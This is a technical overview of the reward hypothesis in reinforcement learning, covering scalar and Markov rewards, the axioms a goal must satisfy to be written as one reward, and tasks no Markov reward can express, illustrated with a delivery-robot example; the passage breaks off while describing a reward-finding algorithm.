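# Single scalar reward and fixed representations as assumptions in reinforcement learning

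## How reinforcement learning scores an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right move. It acts, receives a number that grades what just happened, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives later. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, robots that grasp objects, and the language models behind chatbots.

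Most of this work assumes that a single number per step can express the whole goal, and that the designer can choose in advance how the program, or whatever grades it, describes a situation and then keep that form of description fixed. A designer can independently choose how many signals a system uses, what it computes them from, and whether they change during learning.

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*. For a delivery robot, the state is its location, its remaining charge and which parcels are on board. The agent then picks an *action*, such as turning left. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, and the cycle repeats. States and actions can be long lists of readings and commands, but the reward is always a scalar,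 meaning a single number.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count only the decision-making part of a system as the agent, so a robot's wheels, sensors and casing belong to the environment. The reward calculation is also part of the environment because the agent cannot change it at will, as Sutton and Barto explain in *Reinforcement Learning*, the lecture slides for the field's standard textbook. If a robot could set its own rewards, they would no longer define a task for it.

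The usual mathematical form of the loop is the *Markov decision process*. Its main condition is that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If hot brakes make a collision more likely, the state must include brake temperature. *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey (Murphy, 2025), describes a more general case in which an agent updates an internal state with each observation, while the world has a state of its own that the agent may see only in part. The Markov decision process simplifies this by treating the observation, the agent's internal state and the world's state as the same thing. A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest state or observation and the latest action. A bonus for every tenth delivery is not Markov unless the state includes a count of deliveries.

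A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. For each state it gives the probability of each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Suppose the designer gives the robot +1 for a delivery, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and sets γ at 0.9. The robot delivers a parcel on the first step, hits a bollard on the second, does neither on the third and delivers again on the fourth. The return is 1 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.729, or 0.829. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end (at this rate, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10). It also affects the goal, since at γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

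The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If the robot takes the same four steps on every run but hits the bollard on half of them, its return is 0.829 on the runs with a collision and 1.729 on the others, so the starting state has a value of 1.279. The agent has to learn an estimate of this value, and researchers often call the part that does so a *critic*. The critic can learn before a run ends, because the return from any state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the state after that. After each step, the learning rule adds the reward that arrived to γ times the estimate for the new state, and moves the old estimate some way towards that total.

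Suppose two robots each work a full day, earning +1 per delivery and −1 per collision, with no discounting. One makes ten deliveries and has two collisions, so it scores 8. The other makes eight deliveries without a collision and also scores 8. Nobody can tell from the totals which robot collided with anything, and an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer one way of driving over the other. Rewards can also cancel within a single step. A robot that hands over a parcel and clips a pedestrian at the same moment receives 0, the same reward it gets for standing still.

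If the firm regards a collision as cancelling one delivery, the tie is correct and the total omits nothing the firm cares about. If it does not, the obvious fix is a larger penalty. At minus three per collision, the careless robot's total drops to 4 and the careful one's stays at 8. But a faster careless robot, with fourteen deliveries and two collisions, also scores 8. With any finite penalty, enough extra deliveries make up for a collision, and before training starts the designer has to decide how many deliveries offset one collision, even if the firm has never thought about collisions in that way.

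### The reward hypothesis

The claim that one number is always enough is called the *reward hypothesis*. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit it to Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, and the computer scientist Michael Littman. It holds that any goal or purpose can be described as maximising the expected "cumulative sum" of one scalar signal, the reward. Because the sum is cumulative, a gain at one moment can make up for a loss at another, and because the signal is scalar, a gain of one kind can make up for a loss of a different kind, as with the parcels and collisions above.

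*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are accepted, it follows that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building artificial intelligence.

Sutton and Barto, who are among its proponents, put the point more modestly in their slides. They ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". For example, an agent penalized 1 for every step it spends in a maze learns to leave quickly, and a robot rewarded for forward motion can learn to walk. They add that the agent must be able to measure success explicitly and often, and that the goal should specify what the designer wants but leave open how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for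 taking pieces as well as for winning may learn to take pieces and still lose the game.

Many people still find it hard to accept that a single number can express a goal. Sutton's lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, list the usual complaints that reward seems too small and reductive, and that people want to raise a family or save the planet, not just maximise pleasure and comfort. Part of this unease comes from reading the number as an amount of something, such as pleasure. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for. Multiplying every reward in the delivery example by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the goal is the same. On this view, a number could stand for saving the planet as well as for comfort. However, one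 number may not be able to reproduce every ranking a designer might hold. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can do so only for rankings that satisfy certain axioms.

### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 Silver and three colleagues at DeepMind, including Sutton, went further than the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal can be expressed as a reward. They hypothesised that an agent's intelligence, with all the abilities that belong to it, serves to maximise the agent's reward. In their view, an agent that maximises a single reward well in a world as complicated as the natural one will need, and so will have, perception, memory, language and social skill. They argue that the choice of reward hardly matters. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might, to gather pebbles in great numbers, have to recognise them, understand tides,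 persuade people to help, and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation.

The two claims are easily confused but logically independent. Someone could believe that learning to collect pebbles produces intelligence and still deny that every human purpose can be expressed as a single number.

One argument for a single reward is that it is general. Silver and colleagues point out that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It can also come from a person pressing a thumbs-up button, which allows for goals that nobody can define beforehand. They add that a solution to the general problem covers the special cases, in which they include learning with several objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one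 entry.

A single reward is also appealing because it is simple. If a squirrel acts to minimise hunger, its memory for buried nuts, its planning and its movement work together because they all serve that goal. A theory that gives each ability its own goal has to explain separately why the abilities work together.

Reward also gives an agent a target to learn from along the way. They argue that an agent cannot learn at all from a long or endless stream of experience without intermediate feedback. Their main example, AlphaZero, does not quite fit this claim. The DeepMind program, which taught itself Go and chess, received 0 for every move until the last one, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. But a game of Go ends, the program could play as many games as it needed, and its own value estimates guided it during each game.

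Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience such an agent would need, and they grant that their examples are far narrower than anything an animal faces. The pebble example also shows a further limit, because the collector becomes very capable but uses that capability to collect pebbles. Even if the thesis is entirely true, it doesn't help designers find a reward they would want an agent to pursue.

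Silver and Sutton, two of the four, returned to this problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that pursuing a single reward does not seem, at first sight, to give users a general-purpose system they can steer. They suggest having a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with both the user and the world. For the request "improve my fitness", the network might return some function of heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's reported satisfaction would be used to retune the network over time. The agent still receives one number per step, but what goes into that number can change.

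### Objective, signal and measure

People use the word "reward" for at least three things, and they often switch between them when arguing about whether a reward is right. The *objective* is what the designer wants to bring about. The *signal* is the number the agent learns from. The *measure* is whatever people use to judge the finished system. An *evaluator* is anything that turns behaviour into a signal or a verdict, such as a sensor combined with a formula, a human rater or another neural network.

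For the delivery firm, the objective is that parcels arrive intact and nobody gets hurt. The signal might be +1 when a customer scans a parcel and −1 when the robot's bumper sensor fires. The measure might be injuries and complaints over a month's trial. The bumper sensor is a *proxy* for harm, a stand-in that the firm can read directly, and it doesn't detect a cyclist who swerves round the robot and falls. If the cyclist complains, the fall counts against the robot in the measure but not in the signal. If the cyclist doesn't report it, the fall appears in neither, even though the robot has failed the objective.

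Abel and colleagues separate the objective from the reward signal by assigning them to two characters: Alice, who designs the task, and Bob, who learns it. Bowling and colleagues treat this situation as a separate case, in which the preferences are the designer's and concern what the designer experiences, which may differ from what the agent observes. The signal may also differ from the objective on purpose. Silver and colleagues give the example of evolution, where the objective is reproductive success and an animal learns from an internal reward that promotes it.

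A measure of the agent's performance can also become part of its reward signal. In the fitness example, the user's satisfaction is at first a check on how well the assistant works. Once it is also used to retune the reward network, the developer is indirectly training the assistant to produce reports of satisfaction. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this when they say that the user's feedback could be seen as the overall objective and the computed reward as a means to it. An independent check would then require a different measure, perhaps the user's blood pressure a year later.

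### What "fixed representation" can mean

A *representation* is the set of states or features that an agent or its evaluator uses to describe a situation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of three dogmas of the field. Another is the treatment of learning as finding the solution to a task, when it could equally be adaptation. A designer who expects learning to finish when the task is solved has little reason to plan for anything but a fixed representation. But "fixed" can apply to different parts of a system.

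A fixed representation can mean a fixed set of states on which the designer defines the reward. A Markov reward function is in effect a table with one entry for each state and action, so it can distinguish between situations only where the states do. If the robot's state includes "obstacle ahead" but doesn't distinguish a child from a traffic cone, no choice of numbers will penalize hitting the child more. The current state changes at every step, but the set of possible states stays the same. Sutton contrasts two ways of building that set. Conventional AI describes the external world, as in "block C is on block A". The alternative is a summary of past experience that helps to predict and control what comes next. Engineers can build this summary by hand, as with the last four video frames that one well-known Atari-playing program took as its input, or the agent can learn it. Murphy describes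 the reward as something the agent computes by comparing its internal state with its current goal, which means the agent's own representation limits what it can be rewarded for.

The *features through which a critic estimates value* are separate from the reward. No agent can keep a separate estimate for each of millions of states, so the critic works from a few properties of the state. A very simple critic might compute value as w₁ times the number of parcels on board minus w₂ times the distance to the next address, and learn only the two weights. It then gives the same estimate to any two situations with the same parcels and distance, even if one of the streets is icy. Even if the reward is correct and the robot receives −1 each time it skids into a wall, the critic can't learn that icy streets are more dangerous, because it has no feature for ice. Adding one would fix this, but not the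 problem of the child and the traffic cone.

The last case is the *frozen network inside a learned evaluator*. When developers train a language model, the reward often comes from a *reward model*, a neural network they have first trained to predict which answers people will judge better. In the simplest arrangement, they then freeze its weights while the language model trains against it. The reward model can take any text as input, but its way of telling good texts from bad stops changing when its own training ends. If the language model begins to write a kind of answer that the raters never saw, the reward model still scores it by its resemblance to older ones. Silver and Sutton make a related criticism of human ratings in general, that when raters judge an action without seeing its consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies the raters undervalue. Freezing the reward model preserves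 the raters' blind spots for the whole training run.

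## What a goal must satisfy to be written as one reward

A reward function ranks everything that could happen to the agent, whether or not its designer intends it to. Bowling and colleagues started with the ranking, which they took as the goal, and asked what conditions it must meet for some reward function to reproduce it. Their Markov Reward Theorem shows that a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The theorem doesn't establish which goals people have, so most of the argument is now about the axioms.

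### Goals as rankings of histories

A *history* is a finite record of the agent's alternating observations and actions, starting with an observation. Because the environment and the agent can behave randomly, one policy can produce different histories on different runs. The ranking therefore has to cover probability distributions over histories, which economists call *lotteries*. For example, one lottery might give a 90% chance of a day with ten deliveries and a 10% chance of a day with a collision. A firm that has a goal in this sense can compare that lottery with a guaranteed accident-free day of eight deliveries.

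The ranking does not depend on the environment. It covers histories that may never happen, and the environment determines which lotteries the agent can produce. Bowling and colleagues compare two policies by the lotteries they produce over histories of the same length. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onward, its lottery is always at least as good. This definition works for tasks with a deadline and for tasks that never end.

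A full ranking of policies covers how good each one is, not just which is best. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out that the reward hypothesis would be trivially true if a goal were only a single desired policy, with a fixed action for each state. The designer could give a reward of +1 for every action that matches the policy and −1 for every other action. But a designer who can write that reward already knows what the agent should do, and the reward penalizes all mistakes equally.

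### The four classical axioms

Four of the five axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s in their work on game theory. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

*Completeness* means that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if the apple is at least as good as the banana, and the banana is at least as good as the chocolate, then the apple is at least as good as the chocolate. *Independence* means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. *Continuity* means that if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some lottery between the two is exactly as good as getting the banana for certain.

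Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if someone can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. These numbers come from the break-even points. Suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate has a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between a banana and a lottery with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, the banana has a utility of 0.7.

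The four classical axioms therefore already produce a single number for every history. It is also easy to divide that number among the steps. The reward for a step can simply be the amount by which the step changes the utility of the history so far:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the new step (one observation and one action), and h·t is the history with t added at the end. If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises their expected sum follows the ranking exactly.

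A reward that depends on the history h can be hard to compute. To compute the reward for the thousandth step, an evaluator may need a record of the previous 999, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A Markov reward needs no such record. Assuming that the reward is one number is thus separate from assuming that it depends only on the latest step, and the classical axioms support only the first assumption.

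### The fifth axiom and the formula

Bowling and colleagues call their additional axiom *temporal γ-indifference*. It says that if the same step t comes before two possible futures, A and B, the difference in value between "t, then A" and "t, then B" must equal γ(t) times the difference in value between A and B. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t, but it must be the same for every pair of futures. A past step can therefore make the choice between two futures matter less, but can't reverse which one is preferred.

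A ranking does not contain differences in value, so Bowling and colleagues express the condition as indifference between two lotteries. In the simplest case, γ(t) = 1, each lottery gives the agent A or B with equal probability, and the lotteries differ only in whether the agent must go through t before A or before B. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them, even if it likes A far more than B.

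If a ranking satisfies all five axioms, its utilities obey the formula

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

In this formula, t is the first step and h is the history that follows it, so the left side is the utility of the whole history, t·h. On the right, r(t) is the reward for t, γ(t) is the discount that t applies to everything after it, and u(h) is the utility that h would have by itself.

The formula follows from the axiom when A is the history h and B is the empty history, which has a utility of 0. If r(t) is defined as the utility of a history that consists of t alone, the axiom gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)(u(h) − 0), which is the formula.

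For a history of three steps, repeated use of the formula gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If every step has the same discount, this is the ordinary discounted return. If every discount is 1, it is a plain sum. A discount of 0 acts as the end of a run because later rewards don't count. The person's ranking determines all the discounts, and it determines the rewards except for their overall scale.

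Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure for recovering the reward and the discount from comparisons alone. It sorts the histories in which a step happens once or twice in a row, and finds a break-even point for each. If u(t) is the utility of step t happening once and u(t·t) is the utility of it happening twice, the step's reward is u(t) and its discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For example, a step with a utility of 2 once and 3 twice has a discount of 0.5. The procedure works only if the ranking obeys the axioms, and the designer has to establish beforehand that it does.

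### A taste for variety

An ordinary preference for variety breaks the fifth axiom. Suppose someone eats two pieces of fruit and wants them to be different. Apple then banana and banana then apple each have a utility of 1, while two apples and two bananas each have a utility of 0. The person can rank any lottery over these four histories by the probability that the two fruits differ, so all the classical axioms hold.

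Now suppose that a Markov reward exists, with "eat an apple" and "eat a banana" as the only steps. Apply the formula to the two histories that begin with an apple:

r(apple) + γ(apple)u(banana) = 1

r(apple) + γ(apple)u(apple) = 0

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves γ(apple) × [u(banana) − u(apple)] = 1. Since a discount is never negative, u(banana) − u(apple) must be positive. The same subtraction for the two histories that begin with a banana gives γ(banana) × [u(apple) − u(banana)] = 1, so u(banana) − u(apple) must also be negative. No choice of rewards and discounts can satisfy both conditions.

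It makes sense for the person to want a banana after an apple and an apple after a banana. But the formula allows only one ranking of the second piece of fruit, because the steps contain no information about the first.

The contradiction disappears if the state includes what the person ate last. "Eat a banana" is then a different step depending on whether the last fruit was an apple, a banana or nothing. The designer gives a reward of 1 for a banana after an apple or an apple after a banana, gives 0 for everything else, and sets every discount to 1. The reward was already a scalar, and this change in representation makes it Markov without changing the goal.

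*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) generalizes this repair. It treats two histories as the same internal state if they end in the same world state and lead to the same ranking of everything the agent might do next. Preferences over these internal states are Markov by construction, but there can be many more of them than world states. For example, a person who wants to try all ten fruits in a shop needs a record of which ones they have eaten, and there are 1,024 possible records. Pitis notes that, in the worst case, a world with finitely many states can need uncountably many internal states. The repair is therefore always possible in theory, but a designer whose states are already fixed may not be able to use it.

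### Completeness and values that resist comparison

Critics have attacked completeness more than any other axiom. The game theorist Robert Aumann found it hard to accept even as an ideal for a rational person, and in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) he developed a theory that does without it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues apply the same doubt to reward functions. They ask what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and breakfast, or both happiness and justice. A designer who writes a Markov reward puts every pair of experiences the agent could have on a single scale.

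Two complaints are mixed together here, incommensurability and incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls values *incommensurable* if no common scale of units measures them, and calls two things *incomparable* if no positive relation such as "better than" holds between them. Only incomparability is a problem for the theorem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern start with rankings and build the common scale from them.

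Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on this point, but Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that no two bearers of value are incomparable, and that there are more ways to compare things than people usually suppose. Two careers might be *on a par*, for example, which is different from being equally good. Completeness would still fail in such a case, because the axiom allows only better, worse and equally good.

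*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Hadi's report on a March 2026 seminar, describes a discussion of the painter Gauguin, torn between his family and art. If the two lives were equally good for Gauguin, the offer of a slightly better studio would make him choose art. If the offer would not settle the choice, he is not indifferent between the two lives, and the axiom does not allow for his state of mind.

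Incomplete preferences cannot be represented by a single utility function, but they can be represented by a set of them. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002) proved this, given the other standard axioms and a technical condition on the outcomes. One lottery is at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Aumann (1964), in a correction to an earlier article on such preferences, found one of its theorems false as stated and showed that it holds for preferences defined by finitely many linear functions. An agent built on such a set would need a rule for acting when the functions rank its options differently.

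Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness fails for living things in general. They claim that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist long enough to replicate, and that evolution furthers this goal by producing new ways of life as well as by improving old ones. Nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, because they live in different niches and face different demands. They conclude that no scalar reward can represent the ultimate goal, but say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

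This is a good argument against a single ranking of all species, but the axiom concerns one individual's ranking of its own possible histories. A grasshopper could have a complete ranking of grasshopper lives even if no one can compare those lives with the life of grass. A survival threshold also gives a complete ranking if all that matters is whether the organism survives to replicate. All surviving histories tie, all others tie below them, and a reward of 1 for survival represents this ranking. Hamidi and Deacon need the stronger claim that the surviving histories are incomparable, but their examples support it only across species.

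The practical defence of completeness is that an agent has to act. A robot at a junction turns left or right whether or not its designer can compare the two streets. Hadi reports that the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese made a similar argument about brains. In DeWeese's view, brains value things as different as a walk on the beach and an apple in a common currency, roughly dopamine. Apparent violations of the axioms might then come from the shortcuts that limited brains use.

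An agent that has to choose needs some way to settle hard cases, but its goal may not already contain the answer. If the delivery firm has no view on how much pedestrian annoyance one extra parcel is worth, and an engineer guesses 0.2, the robot will apply that rate on every street as if the firm had chosen it.

### Independence and the value of certainty

The standard objection to independence is an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. One ticket is drawn from 100 numbered tickets, and a person makes two choices about what the tickets pay. The first is between $1 million whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 89, $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 and nothing on ticket 100. The second choice has the same two options, except that tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing in both.

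Many people take the certain million in one case and the gamble in the other. Yet the two cases are identical on tickets 90 to 100 and differ only on tickets 1 to 89, where the payment is the same whichever option the person picks. Under independence, those tickets should not affect the decision.

Bowling and colleagues accept that people often violate the axioms, but reply that how people act is separate from what their goals are. They also defend the independence axiom by appealing to *sequential consistency*, a weaker condition that follows from it. Under this condition, if one way of continuing from an event is better than another, it should be better both while the event is only a possibility and once it has happened.

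An agent with the usual Allais preferences can make a plan that it later abandons. When tickets 1 to 89 pay nothing, it picks the gamble. Suppose it then learns that the drawn ticket is one of the last eleven. It now faces a choice between a certain million and a gamble, and if certainty attracts it as it did before, it will want to switch. It could stick to its plan, but then its choice would depend on prizes it can no longer win, and an outside observer would need to know the history to explain the choice.

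This is a good but incomplete reason to want independence in an agent that plans ahead, because sequential consistency is the weaker condition and an argument for it does not automatically justify independence. Independence also excludes goals that many designers consider reasonable, such as avoiding risk or keeping an expected cost below a limit.

Hamidi and Deacon's other argument is about limits of this kind. They concede that having many drives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. The difficulty, in their view, is that the variables behind those drives have lethal limits, so an animal has to keep each of them within bounds and gains nothing by maximising any one. In their example, an animal gathers food while keeping risk within a survival budget. A strategy that is too dangerous by itself may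 fit the budget when mixed with a safe one, and this can reverse a preference in a way that violates independence. The best plan may even be to choose at random, with equal odds, whether to forage, whereas any scalar reward has a best plan without randomness.

Hamidi and Deacon's conclusion follows for a budget on expected risk, but not from lethal limits alone. If an animal dies below a certain body temperature, a reward function can treat death as a terminal state with no reward afterwards. Maximising expected reward then makes the animal careful near the limit. Their argument does not settle the empirical question of whether animals keep to a risk budget or instead trade risk against food, as they would if they maximised a scalar reward.

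Another response is to keep the axioms but apply them to fewer kinds of chance. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies them to randomness in the environment but not to the agent's random choice of actions. For the environment's part, the axioms still imply a formula with a reward and a discount. The agent can then have a reason to keep its choices somewhat random, which it would not have under the unrestricted axioms.

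### Continuity and outcomes that nothing can offset

Because of continuity, enough extra deliveries can offset a collision under any finite penalty. If a firm holds that no number of deliveries can justify any added chance of killing someone, there is no break-even point, and its preferences violate the continuity axiom.

In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his theorem that a ranking satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence always has a utility, but that the utility may be a list of numbers. These lists are ranked by the first entry where they differ, like words in a dictionary. This is called a *lexicographic* order, and in general no single number can reproduce it.

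Shakerinava and colleagues then study the case of one infinitely bad outcome, where any lottery with any chance of that outcome is assumed to be worse than every lottery without it. Two numbers are then enough to represent the goal, one for the probability of staying safe and one for everything else. In their small planning example, the agent gives up a large reward on one side of a map when the other side is safer. From a starting point where both sides are equally safe, it goes for the reward.

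The result also extends to decisions over many steps. The recursive formula still holds, but the reward becomes a list and the discount becomes a matrix. If the discounts are below 1 and the problem is finite, some policy that uses no randomness or memory of the past is still best from every starting state. The main practical conveniences of ordinary reinforcement learning therefore do not depend on continuity.

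The objection to such goals is that they are extreme. An agent with a strict priority on safety would cancel a year of deliveries to lower the chance of a death by one in a billion. Deliveries would affect its choice only when the estimated probabilities of a death were exactly equal, which almost never happens. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that cannot be traded off may be uncommon, and that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. For example, if the robot has a limited number of routes, a large enough penalty ranks them in the same order as the strict priority would. But the necessary size of the penalty depends on the routes, so a designer who doesn't know the environment in advance cannot choose it safely.

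### How earlier steps affect later ones

The fifth axiom is the one most specific to reinforcement learning. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh clarify it by adding three progressively stricter conditions to the classical four axioms. *Memorylessness* requires that the agent can ignore the path it took when it compares futures from its current state. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that comes after. *Additivity* removes the multiplier, leaving a plain sum of rewards. Under *path-obliviousness*, only the starting and final states count. This suits chess or freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, but not diving or figure skating, where judges score how the athlete got there.

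Bowling and colleagues proved that, given the four classical axioms, their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount can exceed 1. They also proved that their axiom is equivalent to additivity if the discount is always 1.

Most systems add a further restriction by using the same discount at every step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) restates the fifth axiom for that case under the name *fixed discount indifference*. In Pitis's example of what this restriction excludes, a walker on a cliff has three parallel paths and can jump down but never climb back up. The utility of staying on a path forever is 100 for the low path, 50 for the high path, and 0 for the middle path.

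Suppose the best plan from the high path is to start jumping down at once, with a utility of 70, and taking one more step first lowers this to 60. From the middle path, the same two plans have utilities of 80 and 70. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the reward for one step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path and 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path. The discounted rewards then add up to −30 for staying on the high path forever and −20 for staying on the middle path. Both totals are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high one. Pitis proves that this reversal occurs for every fixed discount below 1.

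A separate discount for each path solves the problem. On the high path, a reward of 25 per step and a discount of 0.5 give 50 for staying forever and 60 for waiting one step. On the middle path, a reward of 0 per step and a discount of 0.875 give 0 and 70 for the same two choices.

Pitis derives variable discounts of this kind from seven axioms, four of which are the classical ones. The most important of the other three is *dynamic consistency*, which requires the agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. Pitis allows the discount to exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the weight on later rewards shrinks toward zero in the long run, while Bowling and colleagues cap it at 1.

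Whether these results support the single-reward hypothesis depends on whether the discount counts as part of the reward. Bowling and colleagues treat the discount as part of what "cumulative sum" means, so a goal that needs variable discounts still supports the hypothesis. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude from nearly the same mathematics that a sum of rewards may not be enough and that the agent needs the multiplier as a second number at each step.

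For any goal that satisfies Pitis's axioms and has a best policy, some ordinary reward with a fixed discount keeps that policy best and gives it the correct value in every state. However, this reward may rank worse policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example. This matters because an agent in training follows worse policies nearly all the time, and in a complicated task it may never reach the best one. To write down Pitis's reward, the designer also needs to know the utility of the best policy from every state, which is seldom possible.

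The case for the fifth axiom is mostly practical. Memoryless preferences guarantee that some best policy depends only on the current state, so the agent need not search policies that depend on its whole past. Abel and Ho suggest that the field may have chosen its rules for adding up rewards because they make values easy to compute. They leave open which axioms goals ought to obey.

### Whose goal it is

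So far the goal has been a ranking of the agent's own histories, and the agent can compute its reward from what it has just observed and done. Bowling and colleagues call these *subjective goals*, and use *objective goals* for cases where the ranking belongs to a designer, who may see more than the agent does.

The theorem still holds if the designer's ranking satisfies the five axioms on the designer's own record. The designer then computes the reward, discounts it, and sends it to the agent, which only adds up what it receives. With a discount of 0.9, the agent receives 0.81 for a delivery on the third step. The signal stays at one number per step even if the discount varies.

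A designer can also repair a failure of the fifth axiom without changing what the agent sees. Suppose the person who wants variety owns a kitchen robot that serves one piece of fruit a day and sees the same full bowl every morning. The owner remembers yesterday's fruit, so the owner's record contains everything a Markov reward needs, and the theorem guarantees a correct reward whether or not the robot has a memory. The robot gets 1 for a banana on some days and 0 on others. Without a memory, the best it can do is choose at random, which earns a reward on half the days on average. If it remembers yesterday's fruit, it can earn a reward every day after the first.

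## Tasks that one reward function cannot express

The axioms apply to preferences over every history an agent could have, in any environment, but designers usually start with a task in one environment with a fixed set of states. Abel and colleagues asked whether a Markov reward on those states can always express the task. They found that sometimes no such reward exists, but whether one does depends on what counts as expressing a task.

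### What it means to express a task

A reward expresses a task in the weakest sense if it makes the desired policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh pointed out that this is trivially possible when the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate therefore set this sense aside in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024).

In a stronger sense, a reward function expresses a task only if it separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues distinguish two versions of this requirement. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest return. In the looser version, their returns may differ, but each must be higher than the return of every unacceptable policy.

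In the strongest sense, a reward function expresses a task only if it ranks all policies as the designer would. Skalse and Abate mostly use this sense, because training on a hard problem such as robotics rarely finds the optimal policy. In a small grid world with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best policy but doesn't determine whether walking into the fire is worse than never moving.

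### Acceptable policies with no matching reward

Abel and colleagues give some counterexamples that involve states the agent never reaches. Suppose a robot always turns left at the first junction, and a bridge lies to the right. A designer might accept "turn left, and drive slowly on the bridge" but reject "turn left, and drive fast on the bridge". No reward can distinguish these policies, because they produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues reply that two policies with identical histories should count as equally good. A designer who worries that someone may block the left turn has a preference about a different environment.

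The other kind is more serious. Suppose a robot shuttles between two depots, A and B, and its state is the depot it is at. At each depot it either charges or doesn't. The firm wants it to use exactly one of the two chargers, no matter which, so that the other is free for a second vehicle. Two of the four deterministic policies are therefore acceptable.

The robot visits the depots in the same order under every policy, so its return has a separate part for each depot. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts that charging at A and at B add to the return over the whole run. Relative to never charging, the returns of the four policies are 0, *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Each acceptable policy must have a higher return than never charging, so *a* and *b* must both be positive. But then *a* + *b* is larger than either, so charging at both depots gives the highest return, and no Markov reward works, even under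 the looser version.

Abel and colleagues compare this structure to XOR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They also give a more natural example, in which a robot should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If the state is only the robot's position, no reward can make only these two policies best, because the right next step depends on which way the robot was already going.

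To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of some small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was clearly higher under the looser version. Because these tasks were generated at random and not chosen by people, the shares are weak evidence of how often a real task would fail.

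### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum over states of these discounted visits times the state's reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

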